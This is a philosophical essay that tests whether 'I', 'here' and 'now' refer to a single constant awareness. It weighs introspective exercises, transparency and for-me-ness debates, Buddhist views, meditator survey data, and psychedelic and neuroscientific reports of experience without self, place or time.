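In the first exercise, Ingrid looks inward and tries to find the source of her most basic feeling of "I". She finds the cold, a tune, and the thought that she must look silly. She notices each of these, so none of them seems to be the observer. When she tries to catch the observer, it "takes a jump back" with her and stays out of sight. If she objects that she finds only contents of awareness, Deikman asks her who is looking.

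In the second exercise, she looks straight ahead and then shuts her eyes. Instead of the tram stop, she sees a field of blackness, perhaps with red and yellow tinges. Deikman tells her that her awareness has not changed, and that it continues while thoughts, memories and desires come and go. He then asks her to observe awareness itself, but says she can't, because awareness is the means by which she observes anything.

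His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The contents of experience constantly change.
2. Awareness continues while they change, so it is not one of the contents.
3. The basic "I" is whatever observes the contents.
4. The observer is never among the things it observes, so it is not one of the contents either.
5. Experience consists only of awareness and its contents.
6. So the basic "I" is awareness.

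Without step 5, we could conclude only that neither "I" nor awareness is a content, which doesn't make them the same thing. Step 5 leaves out the human being who has the experience. So does step 4, because Ingrid can observe herself in the glass of the tram shelter. Deikman would answer that she sees only her body there, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to establish, that the observer is something other than a human being. "Ingrid" is also an ordinary answer to his question "Who is looking?"

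Deikman asks the same question of Francisco Varela and his co-authors, who reported in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) searching their experience and finding many forms of awareness but no self or "I". He asks what their "we" refers to, and compares them to travellers in a story from the Vedantic tradition. After the group fords a river, the leader counts everyone except himself and finds one person missing. The others make the same mistake, and they search the river for hours until a passer-by suggests that each of them count himself too. The story shows that people can overlook themselves, but each traveller overlooked a human being whom all his companions had counted.

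The second exercise has a different weakness. With her eyes closed, Ingrid can still feel her feet on the ground and hear the traffic, so if something seems to stay the same, it could be any of these sensations. "My awareness hasn't changed" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that she is still aware, which is true, or that she noticed some item in her experience that was the same before and after. The second reading is difficult to defend if, as Deikman says, awareness has no features, because she would have nothing to compare. She may have failed to notice a change, which is different from noticing that there was none.

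### Knowing awareness by being it

If nobody can observe awareness, it is not obvious how anyone knows about it. If a person could know about their inner observer only by observing it, they would need a second observer to observe the first, a third to observe the second, and so on. Gilbert Ryle pointed out this regress, and philosophers often use it to argue that there is no observing self. Deikman replies that we know the observer "not by observing it but by being it", so no second observer is needed.

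He finds a similar view of the observer in Samkhya, a school of Hindu philosophy that separates *purusa*, the witness, from everything it witnesses, including thoughts and dreams. Albahari starts from Bina Gupta's account of the witness in Advaita Vedānta. Gupta describes the witness as the basis of all knowing but never an object of knowledge, as the element of pure awareness in all knowing, and as "self-luminous". Albahari explains "self-luminous" by comparing the witness to a light, which is not dark even though it does not shine a beam on itself.

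Albahari also holds that witness-consciousness has its own phenomenal character, and explains this using Barry Dainton's distinction between "pure" and "tangible" awareness. Pure awareness is a bare act of sensing that adds nothing to what experience is like beyond what one senses, while tangible awareness does add something. Albahari's witness-consciousness is tangible, which it must be for introspection to provide any evidence of it. People can be more or less mindful of it, but they cannot examine it as they might examine the hum of a refrigerator.

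Advaita itself goes much further. One of its main tenets, according to a list Albahari gives elsewhere, is that a universal consciousness, beyond space and time, is the common backdrop to all individual experience. Introspection could not confirm this, because people cannot check whether the backdrop to their own experience is also the backdrop to anyone else's.

The idea that a person can know something by being it stops the regress, but being something does not usually give a person knowledge of it. Ingrid is a mammal with a particular blood group, and she needed a biology lesson and a blood test to find that out. A defender has to say that awareness is an exception because it reveals itself. That may be true, but the regress does not prove it, since the regress also stops if Ingrid can see a tram without knowing about an inner observer.

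This reply also limits what the exercises can show. Deikman accepts that a person might introspect and fail to find awareness or the "I". If his theory predicts that she will find no observer, finding none does not count against the theory, but it is hardly a discovery of awareness either. Critics who also found no observer can explain the result without assuming that one exists.

### What Hume, James and C. O. Evans found

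Hume reported that whenever he looked into what he called himself, he stumbled on some perception of heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure. He wrote, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception." Ramm (2017), in *Self-Experience*, points out that Hume was looking specifically for something that would unify his perceptions at a single moment and over time. Hume allowed that someone else might perceive something "simple and continued" in himself, and said that he could reason no further with such a person.

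Deikman can accept Hume's report, since he also denies that we can find the observer by looking. But the report is harder to reconcile with the view that we have a feeling that represents the self. Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, think it would be surprising for Hume to deny any awareness of a self if part of his experience had always presented one to him.

When William James looked for what he called the "self of all other selves", he found mainly feelings of bodily activity, including small adjustments in the head that accompany thinking. Duncan (2018), in *Subjectivity as Self-Acquaintance*, quotes him as saying that people have "direct sensible acquaintance" with this self. Like Deikman, James thought there was something to find, but the two disagreed about what it was.

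Deikman objects that James observed these bodily feelings, so they cannot be the observer. Even if that is right, the feelings might explain why people think they have detected a constant background. Howell and Thompson suggest that people are always faintly aware of a bodily "background hum", which includes their heartbeat, muscle tension and the tongue resting against the bottom teeth. Almost all of this remains when people close their eyes, so Deikman's second exercise cannot distinguish his explanation from theirs. Anscombe's sensory-deprivation tank might be a better test, but she only imagined being in it.

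According to Deikman, the philosopher C. O. Evans (not Gareth Evans) began by separating the observer from the observed, but ended by identifying awareness with "unprojected consciousness", the shapeless mass of background content that a person is not attending to. Deikman objects that we can attend to any part of this background, whereas awareness has no parts.

But a background that seems featureless may still have parts, since someone who isn't attending to them may fail to distinguish them. The background could also seem constant while its unattended contents change, just as a crowd can make a steady murmur even though no single voice lasts more than a few seconds.

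### The transparency of experience

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that a person who looks inward at her sensation of blue seems to find only the colour, because the consciousness of it is, as he put it, "diaphanous". Gilbert Harman later gave the example of Eloise, who sees a tree and experiences the colours as features of the tree and its surroundings, never as features of her experience. According to this view, called the transparency thesis, people who try to examine an experience find only the things it is an experience of. If the thesis is true, Ingrid will not find awareness alongside the tram and the cold.

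James came close to saying that there was no consciousness to find, complaining in 1904 that once philosophers have made it perfectly diaphanous, it is "the name of a nonentity" (quoted in Ramm 2019, *Pure Awareness Experience*). Moore was more hopeful, and thought we can distinguish consciousness if we look attentively enough and know that there is something to look for. Albahari and Ramm both take encouragement from this remark, but the second condition is awkward because people who already know what they are supposed to find may report finding it whether or not it was there before.

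Philosophers who accept transparency disagree about how far it goes. Howell and Thompson accept only a weak version, on which people are not directly aware of their experiences as experiences when they are not reflecting. Fred Dretske defended a much stronger version. He held that everything he was aware of would be the same if he were a zombie, so he could learn through introspection what he was aware of, but not that he was aware of it.

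Zahavi and Kriegel, in *For-Me-Ness*, find Dretske's conclusion implausible. They agree that visual experience presents only things in the world, but doubt that the same is true of emotions, because anger and indignation about the same thing seem to differ in more than the properties they attribute to it. They also compare seeing a yellow lemon with registering one subliminally. Both states can represent the same colour and shape, but only the first presents the lemon *to* somebody.

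They are surely right that people can tell that they are conscious. But Ingrid might be able to tell this without detecting an element common to all her experiences. She can also tell that she is awake, for instance, but few people would infer that she does so by noticing a constant feeling of wakefulness.

### Pointing at the looker

Ramm tries to follow Moore's advice using exercises that Douglas Harding, a British architect and mystic, devised for the purpose. Ingrid points at a wall, then at the floor and her foot, and slowly moves her finger up her body, noticing colours and shapes. Finally she points at the place where other people see her face. Ramm tells her to go by how things seem rather than by what she believes. She then seems to be pointing at a gap with no colour or shape. Harding recalled first noticing this gap in the Himalayas, when he looked down and saw a khaki shirtfront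 that ended at the top in "absolutely nothing whatever".

Ramm next has her hold up a hand and ask where she is looking at it from. She seems to be looking from directly opposite the hand, where the gap is, rather than from its left or right. Ramm concludes that the gap is a good candidate for pure awareness.

The obvious objection is that Ingrid has only found a blind spot, since eyes cannot look backwards. Daniel Dennett remarked that "an absence of information is not the same as information about an absence". Ramm replies that if Ingrid moves her hand sideways out of her visual field, she experiences nothing where it went, not even emptiness. An open doorway, by contrast, looks empty. The place she is looking from seems to Ramm more like the doorway than the region beyond the visual field, except that this gap also seems to be aware.

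A second objection is that the sense of looking from here comes only from the geometry of vision, which arranges scenes around a viewpoint. Ramm replies by repeating Deikman's exercise. With the eyes closed, there is only blackness and no scene to arrange, but the sense of being aware from here remains. Hearing and the felt position of the body might supply a centre instead, but Ramm thinks they vary too much to explain something constant. Ramm also asks why *I* should seem to be at the centre, since the centre of a scene is only a point.

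The comparison between the doorway and the edge of the visual field is useful because readers can repeat it. But Ingrid knows that she is pointing at her own head, and she can feel her face and the angle of her arm. That knowledge alone might make the gap seem "aware" when the doorway does not. Ramm asks readers to set such beliefs aside, but those beliefs may still affect how things seem.

Ramm also argues that awareness must be colourless, since a red awareness would tint everything, like red cellophane. The argument assumes that we experience colours through awareness as we see them through a transparent sheet. But things can represent colours in other ways. A sentence printed in black can accurately describe a red scarf. We can rely on the cellophane comparison only if we already know that awareness is more like a sheet than a sentence.

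Ramm's exercises connect "I" with "here", but "here" is the region opposite Ingrid's hand, which Ramm describes as an unbounded opening that contains the visual scene. Deikman says that awareness has no spatial dimensions. If they are describing the same awareness, at least one description must be wrong or metaphorical. If Ramm's is metaphorical, the exercise no longer shows that "here" refers to awareness.

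### From "whenever I check" to "always"

Suppose the exercises work, and Ingrid finds a background awareness every time she looks for one. She might infer that it is always there. Howell and Thompson compare this inference to the "refrigerator light illusion", which they credit to Ned Block. People find the light on whenever they open a refrigerator, and might conclude that it is always on, although opening the door switches it on.

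Howell and Thompson explain how checking could produce the feeling that an experience is one's own. When Ingrid's wrist hurts, she grabs it, and nothing in the pain presents her as the one who is hurting. If she then reflects on the pain, she brings assumptions to it, such as that every experience must belong to someone and that no two people can share one. She claims the pain as hers, and doing so produces the feeling of ownership.

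Their explanation concerns ownership, but one can extend it to awareness, which is what interests Deikman. When he tells Ingrid to notice her awareness, she begins to think about being aware. That thought might then accompany everything else she experiences until she stops the exercise.

Howell and Thompson take the outline of their view from Jean-Paul Sartre, who was arguing against Husserl. Husserl wrote that the ego seems to be permanently present and belongs to every experience, with its "glance" passing through the experience to the object. Sartre thought that an ego inside consciousness would cut into it "like an opaque blade". On his view, when Ingrid runs for a tram, she is completely absorbed in the tram and its closing doors, and there is no "me" in her experience until she reflects.

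*'I' without 'I am'* (Nizamis, 2012) explains that Husserl set aside the world that appears to consciousness and found that consciousness itself remained, as a "residuum". This method does not settle whether the ego exists before reflection, because a philosopher who uses it is already reflecting, and Sartre can say that the ego appeared only when the reflection began.

The refrigerator comparison shows that the inference is unsafe, but the conclusion could still be true. Some refrigerators have a faulty switch that keeps the light on, and a camera left inside would reveal this. The closest equivalent for experience is remembering moments when one was not reflecting, and Howell and Thompson say that such moments seem impersonal when they recall them.

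Defenders also appeal to memory. As Millière reconstructs their argument in *Constitutive Self-Consciousness*, a person can later remember any conscious experience she has had, and she can remember only events she was aware of at the time. So she must have been aware of every experience while she was having it.

Millière answers with the example of an operagoer who remembers the dissonant chord near the start of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*. Remembering the chord as she heard it and remembering her experience of hearing it seem to be the same act. So in the opera house she need not have been aware of both the chord and her hearing of it. Millière adds that memory partly reconstructs the past using imagination, and that people may recognise a memory as coming from their own experience by features such as its level of detail.

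This also makes Howell and Thompson's recollections less reliable. If memory can add a sense of self that was absent at the time, it can presumably leave out one that was present.

Ramm is inclined to think that awareness is always aware of itself, but allows that the sense of being aware may disappear when a person is completely absorbed in something. Awareness would then still be present, but not aware of itself. On this view, such moments are not counterexamples to the claim that awareness is constant, but introspection cannot support the claim for those moments. A defender could instead define conscious experience as including awareness, but this would not show that there is a felt background.

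### From "had by someone" to "a sense of someone"

Many philosophers in the tradition of Husserl and Sartre hold that every experience includes some awareness of itself before anyone reflects on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* attributes to Roman Ingarden the view that an experience without this awareness would not be an experience. Dan Zahavi's concept of "for-me-ness" is the best-known recent version of the idea that experience includes awareness of itself.

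Zahavi and Kriegel introduce for-me-ness by comparing seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The experiences differ in both object and type, but each is like something *for you*. They describe for-me-ness as the way in which the smell of mint, or anything else, is given to the person who experiences it, not as a separate sensation comparable to the smell. They therefore don't take Hume's failure to find a self as evidence against it. They also think that a consciousness containing nothing but for-me-ness is impossible, so their view doesn't support the claim that awareness can occur without contents.

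They distinguish two readings of the idea. On the deflationary reading, an experience has to occur in somebody, just as horse-riding requires a horse. On their own reading, being for somebody is also part of what the experience is like. The deflationary reading is hard to dispute, but theirs does not follow from it.

Howell and Thompson show why by comparing experiences to liver activity. Ingrid's liver activity is hers, but she doesn't feel that it is hers. There is something it is like to have an experience, unlike liver activity, but it doesn't follow that its being hers is part of what it is like. They make the same point about "now". Every experience occurs at some time, and whenever Ingrid introspects, that time is now, but it doesn't follow that her experiences contain a feeling of "now-ness".

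Duncan argues that a person could be aware of an experience without being aware of herself as its subject, just as someone can be aware of a house, and even know that it has an owner, without being aware of the owner. Duncan thinks that people are directly acquainted with themselves as subjects, but holds that this needs a separate account, because calling experiences "given" to someone does not explain how she herself appears in them.

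Zahavi argues that a person's experiences share a felt element. He asks readers to imagine seeing a green apple, then a yellow lemon, and then remembering the lemon. The object and the type of experience have both changed, yet the first and last experiences seem to have something in common that neither shares with another person's experience. Howell and Thompson agree that the two have something in common, since both are experiences and belong to the same subject, but they doubt that this gives them a common feel.

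Sebastián (2012), in *Experiential Awareness*, gives a more gradual version of the argument. Experiences of two shades of red resemble each other more than either resembles an experience of green. All three share something that distinguishes them from experiences of shape, and all visual experiences are in a sense alike. Continuing in this way, he concludes that all experiences share the feature of being marked as the subject's own.

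Millière replies that this counts the same thing twice. A red scarf and a blue tram are both coloured, but being coloured is not a second colour that the scarf has in addition to red. Similarly, all conscious experiences are alike in that there is something it is like to have them, but this is not a further ingredient in what each of them is like. So the resemblance Sebastián describes may be real even if experiences share no particular felt element.

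Kriegel answers that for-me-ness could be both one element of experience and something the other elements depend on, just as a keystone is one stone in an arch that would collapse without it. Millière accepts that experience could be like this, and suggests that a background of pure awareness could be the keystone. But this would be a substantial claim about how experience works, and it doesn't follow from the fact that experiences are always somebody's. Philosophers who introspect disagree about whether they find such an element.

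Zahavi also imagines identical twins, Mick and Mack, whose experiences are exactly alike. Mick lives through only his own experience, so from his point of view the two experiences are very different. Millière takes this to show that each experience contributes to the mental life of only one subject. The example cannot show that Mick's experience has a special feel, because Zahavi stipulates that it feels exactly like Mack's.

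A constant feeling would not necessarily be a feeling of oneself. Howell and Thompson ask what would make an inner hum a sense of "me" rather than a sense of "now". Someone who thinks "I", "here" and "now" refer to a single awareness might answer that the hum is a sense of all three. But if the hum is no more connected with "I" than with "now", its presence gives no reason to think that either word refers to it.

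Disagreement over what people find in introspection is hard to resolve. *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?* discusses philosophers who agree that every experience involves some inner awareness but disagree about whether this includes the subject or only the experience. Drawing on introspection, the paper describes the awareness as including the subject, but it admits that an opponent can simply reject this description. It therefore relies on an argument about what mental states are. If Ingrid's pain is something like a fact, with Ingrid as one of its parts, then she cannot be aware of her pain without being aware of herself.

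Howell and Thompson use an example to question this step. A person can see a caterpillar's greenness without realising that a caterpillar is there. Ingrid might likewise be aware of a pain that is in fact hers without any sense of herself. Even if the argument succeeds, the self she is aware of is whatever has the pain, which could be a human being.

### Experience without an owner

Buddhist authors question whether experience needs an owner. Nizamis summarises the arguments of the early Pali texts. Whatever a person regards as her self is one or more of five "aggregates": bodily form, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness. She can't control them well enough to prevent suffering, and they are impermanent, so it is a mistake to regard them as a self. The texts also reject a self separate from experience. They explain the continuity of experience by each event's dependence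 on others, so no permanent self is needed to connect the events.

This account also offers an explanation of why people believe in a lasting self. In a passage that Howell and Thompson quote, Albahari suggests that people identify with some of their thoughts and feelings, which then seem to be part of the point of view from which they see the world. This process constructs their sense of self, although they feel as if they are discovering a self that already existed.

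Since consciousness is one of the five aggregates, the most straightforward reading is that it is as impermanent as the others, which contradicts the claim that awareness is constant. Nizamis instead reads the texts as rejecting the thought "I am", in which a person identifies with her body or mind, but not subjectivity. The Buddha still says "I directly knew", and he still feels severe physical pain. Nizamis concludes that consciousness is always subjective but is not a self, whether permanent or impermanent.

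This is close to Deikman's view that awareness is not a person. But Nizamis also denies that pure consciousness is an individual being with an identity of its own. The constancy claim requires the awareness in which Ingrid feels cold this morning to be the same one in which she felt cold yesterday, and Nizamis's denial leaves it unclear what would make them the same.

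## Reports of awareness without self, place or time

Some people report being aware with no sense of who or where they were, or of time passing. Most of the reports below come from meditators and users of psychedelic drugs. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* adds other settings, including falling asleep, waking from anaesthesia, sensory deprivation and near-death experiences.

Suppose Ingrid Solberg comes home from a retreat with such a report. If it is accurate, awareness can occur without most of its usual contents. This gives the core claim some support, and it gives the constancy claim an example of awareness that remained when many contents had gone. But the report weakens the link between awareness and the three words. If "I", "here" and "now" all refer to awareness, Ingrid should still find them when little but awareness is left, yet many people report that these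 are what disappeared.

A defender of the view that "I", "here" and "now" refer to a single awareness can reply that people who report losing self, place and time lost only the everyday "I", "here" and "now", meaning a personality, a room and a clock. If so, they should keep using the three words for whatever remained, but only some of them do.

### A survey of meditators

The philosopher Jennifer Windt introduced the term "minimal phenomenal experience" for the simplest form of conscious experience. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) looked for it in meditation. Their working hypothesis was that it lacks any sense of time, location, agency or being someone.

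They surveyed meditators online in early 2020 and based their analysis on 1,403 people, with a median age of 52. Each respondent chose one experience of "pure awareness" and answered 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They settled on twelve groups. A question's "loading" on a group shows how strongly it belongs there, with 0 meaning not at all and a minus sign meaning that the answers run the opposite way. These are the loadings for the questions closest to "I", "here" and "now":

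| Question about | Time, Effort and Desire | Wakeful Presence | Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| the passage of time | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| an experience of "now" | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| an experience of "here" | 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| a sense of self | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.37 |

Respondents' answers about "here" and "now" grouped together, but their answers about the sense of self fell mainly into another group, as did those about the passage of time. A strong experience of "now" would therefore be little guide to whether time seemed to pass. If respondents had been using "self", "here" and "now" for a single awareness, their answers to all three questions should have grouped together. This is only modest evidence against a single awareness, because respondents may have taken "a sense of self" to mean their ordinary personality.

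The loadings show only how the answers varied together, not how many people lost their sense of self, place or time. The twelve groups account for 44 per cent of the variation, and the model fitted poorly when Gamma and Metzinger allowed each question to belong to only one group. They had included two nearly identical questions about "radiance" as a check, and only about half of the respondents gave the two questions answers within ten points of each other.

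One question, close to the constancy claim, was whether pure awareness had "recognized itself as that awareness which had always been present" in past experiences. Respondents could not check those past experiences, so agreement would show only that the experience seemed to reveal something about the past, as déjà vu does.

### What the meditators wrote

Respondents could also describe an experience in their own words, and 841 of their reports were usable. Metzinger (2024) prints more than 500 of them in *The Elephant and the Blind*. The instructions asked for any "awareness of awareness", whether or not the person was experiencing anything else, so many of the reports describe states with other content. Metzinger calls an episode "full absorption" when awareness itself is all that the person can report afterwards. These episodes typically last seconds or minutes, and Metzinger writes that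 during them "the here and the now have been suspended."

In the printed extracts, self, place and time disappear in different combinations:

| Participant | Self | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1662 | nobody "owned" the experience | not mentioned | passing, but as a "static flow" |
| 2241 | "only I and this space exist" | an empty space | not described as missing |
| 3330 | not mentioned | space remained | stopped |
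| 3132 | disappeared first | "all here" | disappeared later, leaving "now" |
| 3268 | no thoughts or feelings | no sense of space | no sense of time |

Metzinger chose the reports and grouped them by theme, so they show which combinations people describe, but not how common each is. But they make it hard to treat the loss of self, place and time as a single event. A defender of the unity claim can still say that one awareness was present throughout and only its contents changed.

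Metzinger was surprised by how many people wrote about space. They often described it as boundless and without a centre, and many said it remained when time had gone. These reports are hard to reconcile with Ramm's pointing exercise, in which "here" was the place Ingrid seemed to be looking from, because a space without a centre has no such place. However, participant 3621 described awareness as coming from "a constant center", so the reports conflict on this point too.

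"Now" in these reports can mean either the present moment, which is part of time, or the absence of any sense of time. Metzinger suspects that some meditators have timeless experiences but later say they were "fully in the present moment" because they learned to talk that way in their meditation training. Participant 3132 may therefore have said "now" out of habit.

The term "contentless" is also unclear. Before the survey, Metzinger had identified six recurring features in the literature on pure awareness, including wakefulness and low complexity. Gamma and Metzinger explain that low complexity has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, deliberate thought and mind-wandering have stopped, but the person may still hear birdsong or feel an aching knee. On the strong reading, there is nothing to report except awareness. Only a state that fits the strong reading would show that awareness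 can occur without other contents.

### Awareness in dreamless sleep

Several Indian traditions hold that awareness can continue through dreamless sleep. Only 25 of the 1,403 respondents clearly confirmed experiencing this. Participant 58, whose report Metzinger prints, realised while asleep that they were meditating, with no awareness of a body or of the surroundings. The main contents were light and awareness. But the participant also writes, "I decided to switch focus to the light", so someone was apparently still making decisions, even without any awareness of place.

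A sense of time can also remain. Metzinger quotes a practitioner of Transcendental Meditation who used to lay her head on the pillow and wake up what seemed like seconds later, but then began to notice time passing and to experience sleep "all night long". Windt has described dreamless sleep experience as "pure subjective temporality", a bare sense of time with no "I" in it. If Windt is right, a person can have something like "now" without "I" or "here". Many waking meditators, by contrast, report space without time.

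These people judged for themselves that they were in dreamless sleep. An online survey could not record their brain waves, so some may have been drowsy, or dreaming about meditating.

Advaita Vedānta also has an argument based on ordinary sleep. When people wake up and say "I slept well and knew nothing", Advaitins regard this as a memory and infer that the sleeper was aware of knowing nothing. But Ingrid could infer that she slept well and knew nothing because she feels rested, it is seven o'clock and she remembers nothing since eleven. The constancy claim covers only experiences, so it does not depend on this argument.

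### Ego dissolution under psychedelics

Researchers who study psychedelics usually ask about "ego dissolution". *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* criticizes researchers for defining it in a single sentence, if at all, and for leaving "self", "dissolution" and "unity" unexplained. The most widely used measure is the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which has eight items. According to *Evaluation of the peak experience scale as a rapid assessment tool*, researchers average the answers into one score. One item is about the dissolution of "my 'self' or ego" and another is about feeling "at one with the universe". A person could agree with only one of these, and the average wouldn't show which. The score also doesn't measure the loss of place or time separately.

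The term "ego dissolution" can cover different experiences. In *After the Trip*, an interview study of healthy people who had taken psilocybin, one participant's sense of self was "almost gone" and merging with a world of swirls. Another said "I am not actually this body, I am a soul". The study discusses both under ego dissolution, but the second participant had lost a sense of being a body and was quite sure of being a soul, which is closer to believing in a Cartesian ego than to losing one.

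*Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One* (Coseru, 2024) includes an account of a more complete loss by Sean, a volunteer in Rick Strassman's research on DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic. Sean saw a yellow-white light "directly in front of me". He described the light then consuming him, leaving him "devoid of self, of thought, of time, of space", though the light and a feeling of ecstasy remained. His account is evidence that awareness can occur without a sense of self, place or time, but not that it can occur without contents.

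### Brain measurements

*The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* reports the first group study to use a powerful 7-tesla MRI scanner on jhana, a series of eight increasingly refined states of concentration. As meditators moved through these states, activity shifted from the front of the brain towards the back, and the usual hierarchy among cortical regions flattened. The study concludes that awareness persists despite "radically reduced narrative thought and sensory content". But some content remained, and inner narrative is only one part of what people mean by a sense of self.

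Other meditators aim for a state in which experience stops altogether. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* distinguishes this from non-dual awareness, in which experience continues but does not seem to belong to anyone. If experience really stops, the state is no exception to the constancy claim. But it is hard to know whether it has stopped, because someone who remembers nothing of the last hour may have been unconscious or aware of nothing memorable.

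Research on psychedelics has found many brain changes that correlate with ego dissolution. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a review, associates it with weaker connections between the parahippocampal and retrosplenial cortices, a breakdown of the "salience network" and less communication between the two halves of the brain. *The Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Ego Dissolution* cites an LSD study that linked ego dissolution to changes in the connectivity of the angular gyrus and the insula. The parahippocampal and retrosplenial cortices also help people remember and find their way around, so a weaker connection between them could reflect a disturbed sense of place as easily as a lost self, and a questionnaire that measures only one thing cannot show which.

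Brain scans of non-dual awareness are also hard to interpret. *Without birth, without death* asks whether researchers can distinguish its signature in the brain from those of the bliss, visual patterns and feelings of unity that accompany it, or from the lasting effects of years of practice. *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators* adopts the view, very close to the constancy claim, that non-dual awareness is always present, even in sleep, but usually hidden. A study that assumes this may show what happens in the brain when people notice such an awareness, but it cannot be evidence that the awareness was always there.

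### Whether such states have a subject

Metzinger argues that awareness can occur without a self. He defines a subject in terms of an "epistemic agent model", the brain's model of the person as someone who wants to know things and can control her own thoughts and attention. When Ingrid tries to follow her breath, her brain has such a model, and she takes herself to be what it depicts. During full absorption, he says, the model is absent, and the experience may not even have a geometrical point of view. Awareness still "knows itself" without anyone who knows it. Metzinger concludes that consciousness may not be a subjective phenomenon.

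Metzinger's definition of a subject is demanding. He says the same model collapses whenever the mind wanders, and that people lack control over their minds for roughly two-thirds of their conscious lives. When Ingrid daydreams on the tram, she isn't directing her thoughts, but the daydream still appears to her. So even if nobody was in control during a meditation, the experience may still have appeared to someone.

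Coseru thinks an experience has to appear to someone to be an experience. States without a sense of self, place or time therefore either have some subjective character, or there is nothing it is like to be in them. He holds that every conscious experience includes awareness of itself as well as of whatever else it presents, without a second act of observation. A person can mistake mist for smoke but cannot be wrong about being conscious. Coseru concludes that experience is always *for* someone, though it need not include a sense of belonging to someone, which infants and animals may lack.

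Metzinger could accept much of this, since he also says that pure awareness is aware of itself. He and Coseru disagree about whether awareness that presents itself must present itself to someone. Coseru thinks this is necessarily true, because having an experience and reporting it both presuppose a subject. That seems right if "subject" means whoever has the experience. But, as Howell and Thompson argued about ownership, it doesn't follow that the experience includes any sense of a subject. And if Coseru is right, every experience presents itself, but that doesn't mean a single awareness lasts from one experience to the next.

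Sebastián accepts that people can lose many kinds of self-awareness and defends only a minimal one. He compares it with the way visual experience involves "here". Suppose Ingrid stands in a square and sees the town hall to the right of the church. Her experience is accurate only relative to where she is standing, though she doesn't see an object called "here". Similarly, he argues, an experience has a content she would express as "I am in this state", though she doesn't experience a self as an object. A meditator who finds no self among the objects of experience may therefore still have a first-person perspective.

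Sebastián applies this to a 2013 study in which Dor-Ziderman and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 16 meditators. At one stage they asked the meditators to experience the present moment without being at its centre. The four most advanced reported experience without a sense of agency or ownership. In the most striking report, a meditator described an experience that "had no address" and no subject, then qualified this by saying that it was "not 100%" but that there was no object there "running the show". Sebastián takes this to mean that the sense of the self as an object had gone. He interprets dreamless sleep similarly. If people are aware during it, their experience may be "I am in a state without content" rather than "there is nothing".

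His reading fits the reports, but it is difficult to think of a report it would not fit, since we can always turn "there was no I" into "I was in a state with no I". It also does little to support the reference claim, because the minimal perspective leaves open what kind of thing the subject is, and the subject could be a human being. Sebastián also does not think that "here" is always present. Someone who feels happy, or wonders whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, need not experience anything as being in a place. On his view, the first-person perspective may be constant while the spatial one comes and goes, which is hard to reconcile with the unity claim.

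Metzinger's own account also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that awareness is the core of consciousness. Gamma and Metzinger describe minimal phenomenal experience as an unstructured kind of content. They suggest that it is a model of an inner "space of knowing", in which a person could perceive, attend and think. If so, pure awareness is one more thing that the brain represents, although an unusually simple one, and the meditator has reduced the contents of experience to a single content rather than reached something more fundamental behind them.

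### Remembering a state without a self

Gamma and Metzinger raise an objection to their own method, which is that claiming to remember a state without a self seems contradictory. In a strict sense, they say, autobiographical memory represents events that a person experienced as happening to herself. A state without a self could not be one of these events, so anyone who claims to remember it in this way undermines the claim.

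The contradiction disappears if we distinguish being there from having a sense of being there. Ingrid was on her cushion, and the experience was hers, even if nothing in it felt like being Ingrid. Similarly, Participant 3268 reported being completely without time for "seconds or minutes", which is consistent because an experience can last two minutes and not seem to last at all.

It is still puzzling how the memory came to be about oneself. Gamma and Metzinger suggest that people may store or retrieve an episode without a self as if it had happened to a self, but add that nobody has gathered the evidence yet. Advaitins similarly say that the ordinary ego returns on waking and takes the impression left by sleep as its own. Sebastián thinks it simpler to suppose that a minimal "I" was there from the start. All three explanations are possible, and Ingrid's memory would seem the same to her under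 each, so she could not use it to choose between them.

She might also have lost some forms of self-awareness and kept others. Millière distinguishes several, including thoughts about one's own life, the sense of owning a body and the sense of being located somewhere. Someone who lost the last two might well say "I was gone" but have kept enough self-awareness to form an ordinary memory. Others report that their sense of self expanded. Participant 2878 wrote, "Everything was within me". Once the boundary between a person and her surroundings disappears, she could describe the same experience as "nothing was me" or "everything was me".

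Some of the survey's respondents recalled events from decades earlier. Gamma and Metzinger had asked for an experience that was especially striking or easy to remember, and they noticed that some people described rare and dramatic episodes instead of typical ones. They also point out that during full absorption a person has no intention or capacity to describe, categorise or memorise the state, so the whole description has to come afterwards.

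### Training and expectation

Many meditators know beforehand what they are supposed to find, and Metzinger calls the influence of this on their reports "theory contamination". He checked for it in reports of witness consciousness, the sense that an impersonal observer is watching everything. Teachers of Transcendental Meditation tell their students to expect this experience and to regard it as progress, while many other schools hardly mention it. Among the 359 respondents who scored high on witness consciousness, 16 per cent practised Transcendental Meditation, compared with 13.5 per cent of 1,000 low scorers. Metzinger infers that the experience mostly occurs independently of people's beliefs. The comparison is useful but weak, since someone who practises Zen can also read about the witness. Most respondents did not score high, even though they had chosen to describe an experience of pure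 awareness. A defender of the constancy claim has to say that the witness was present and that these respondents overlooked it.

Beliefs may change the experience itself as well as the description. People with depersonalisation disorder also feel like outside observers of their own thoughts and actions, and often find this frightening. Metzinger thinks a person's background beliefs may help determine whether such a state feels like an illness or an achievement.

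Sebastián notes that Hindu meditators tend to describe the deepest absorption as the self's union with the divine, while Buddhists tend to describe it as the absence of a self. They may be having different experiences, or describing similar ones in the terms they have learned. He makes the same point about psychedelics. Aldous Huxley and Timothy Leary taught Western users to interpret their trips through Asian religion, and Leary drew on the *Tibetan Book of the Dead*. People in Mesoamerica and Amazonia, who have long taken similar drugs, report meeting spirits and gaining power from them. Sebastián knows of no reports of ego loss from these regions.

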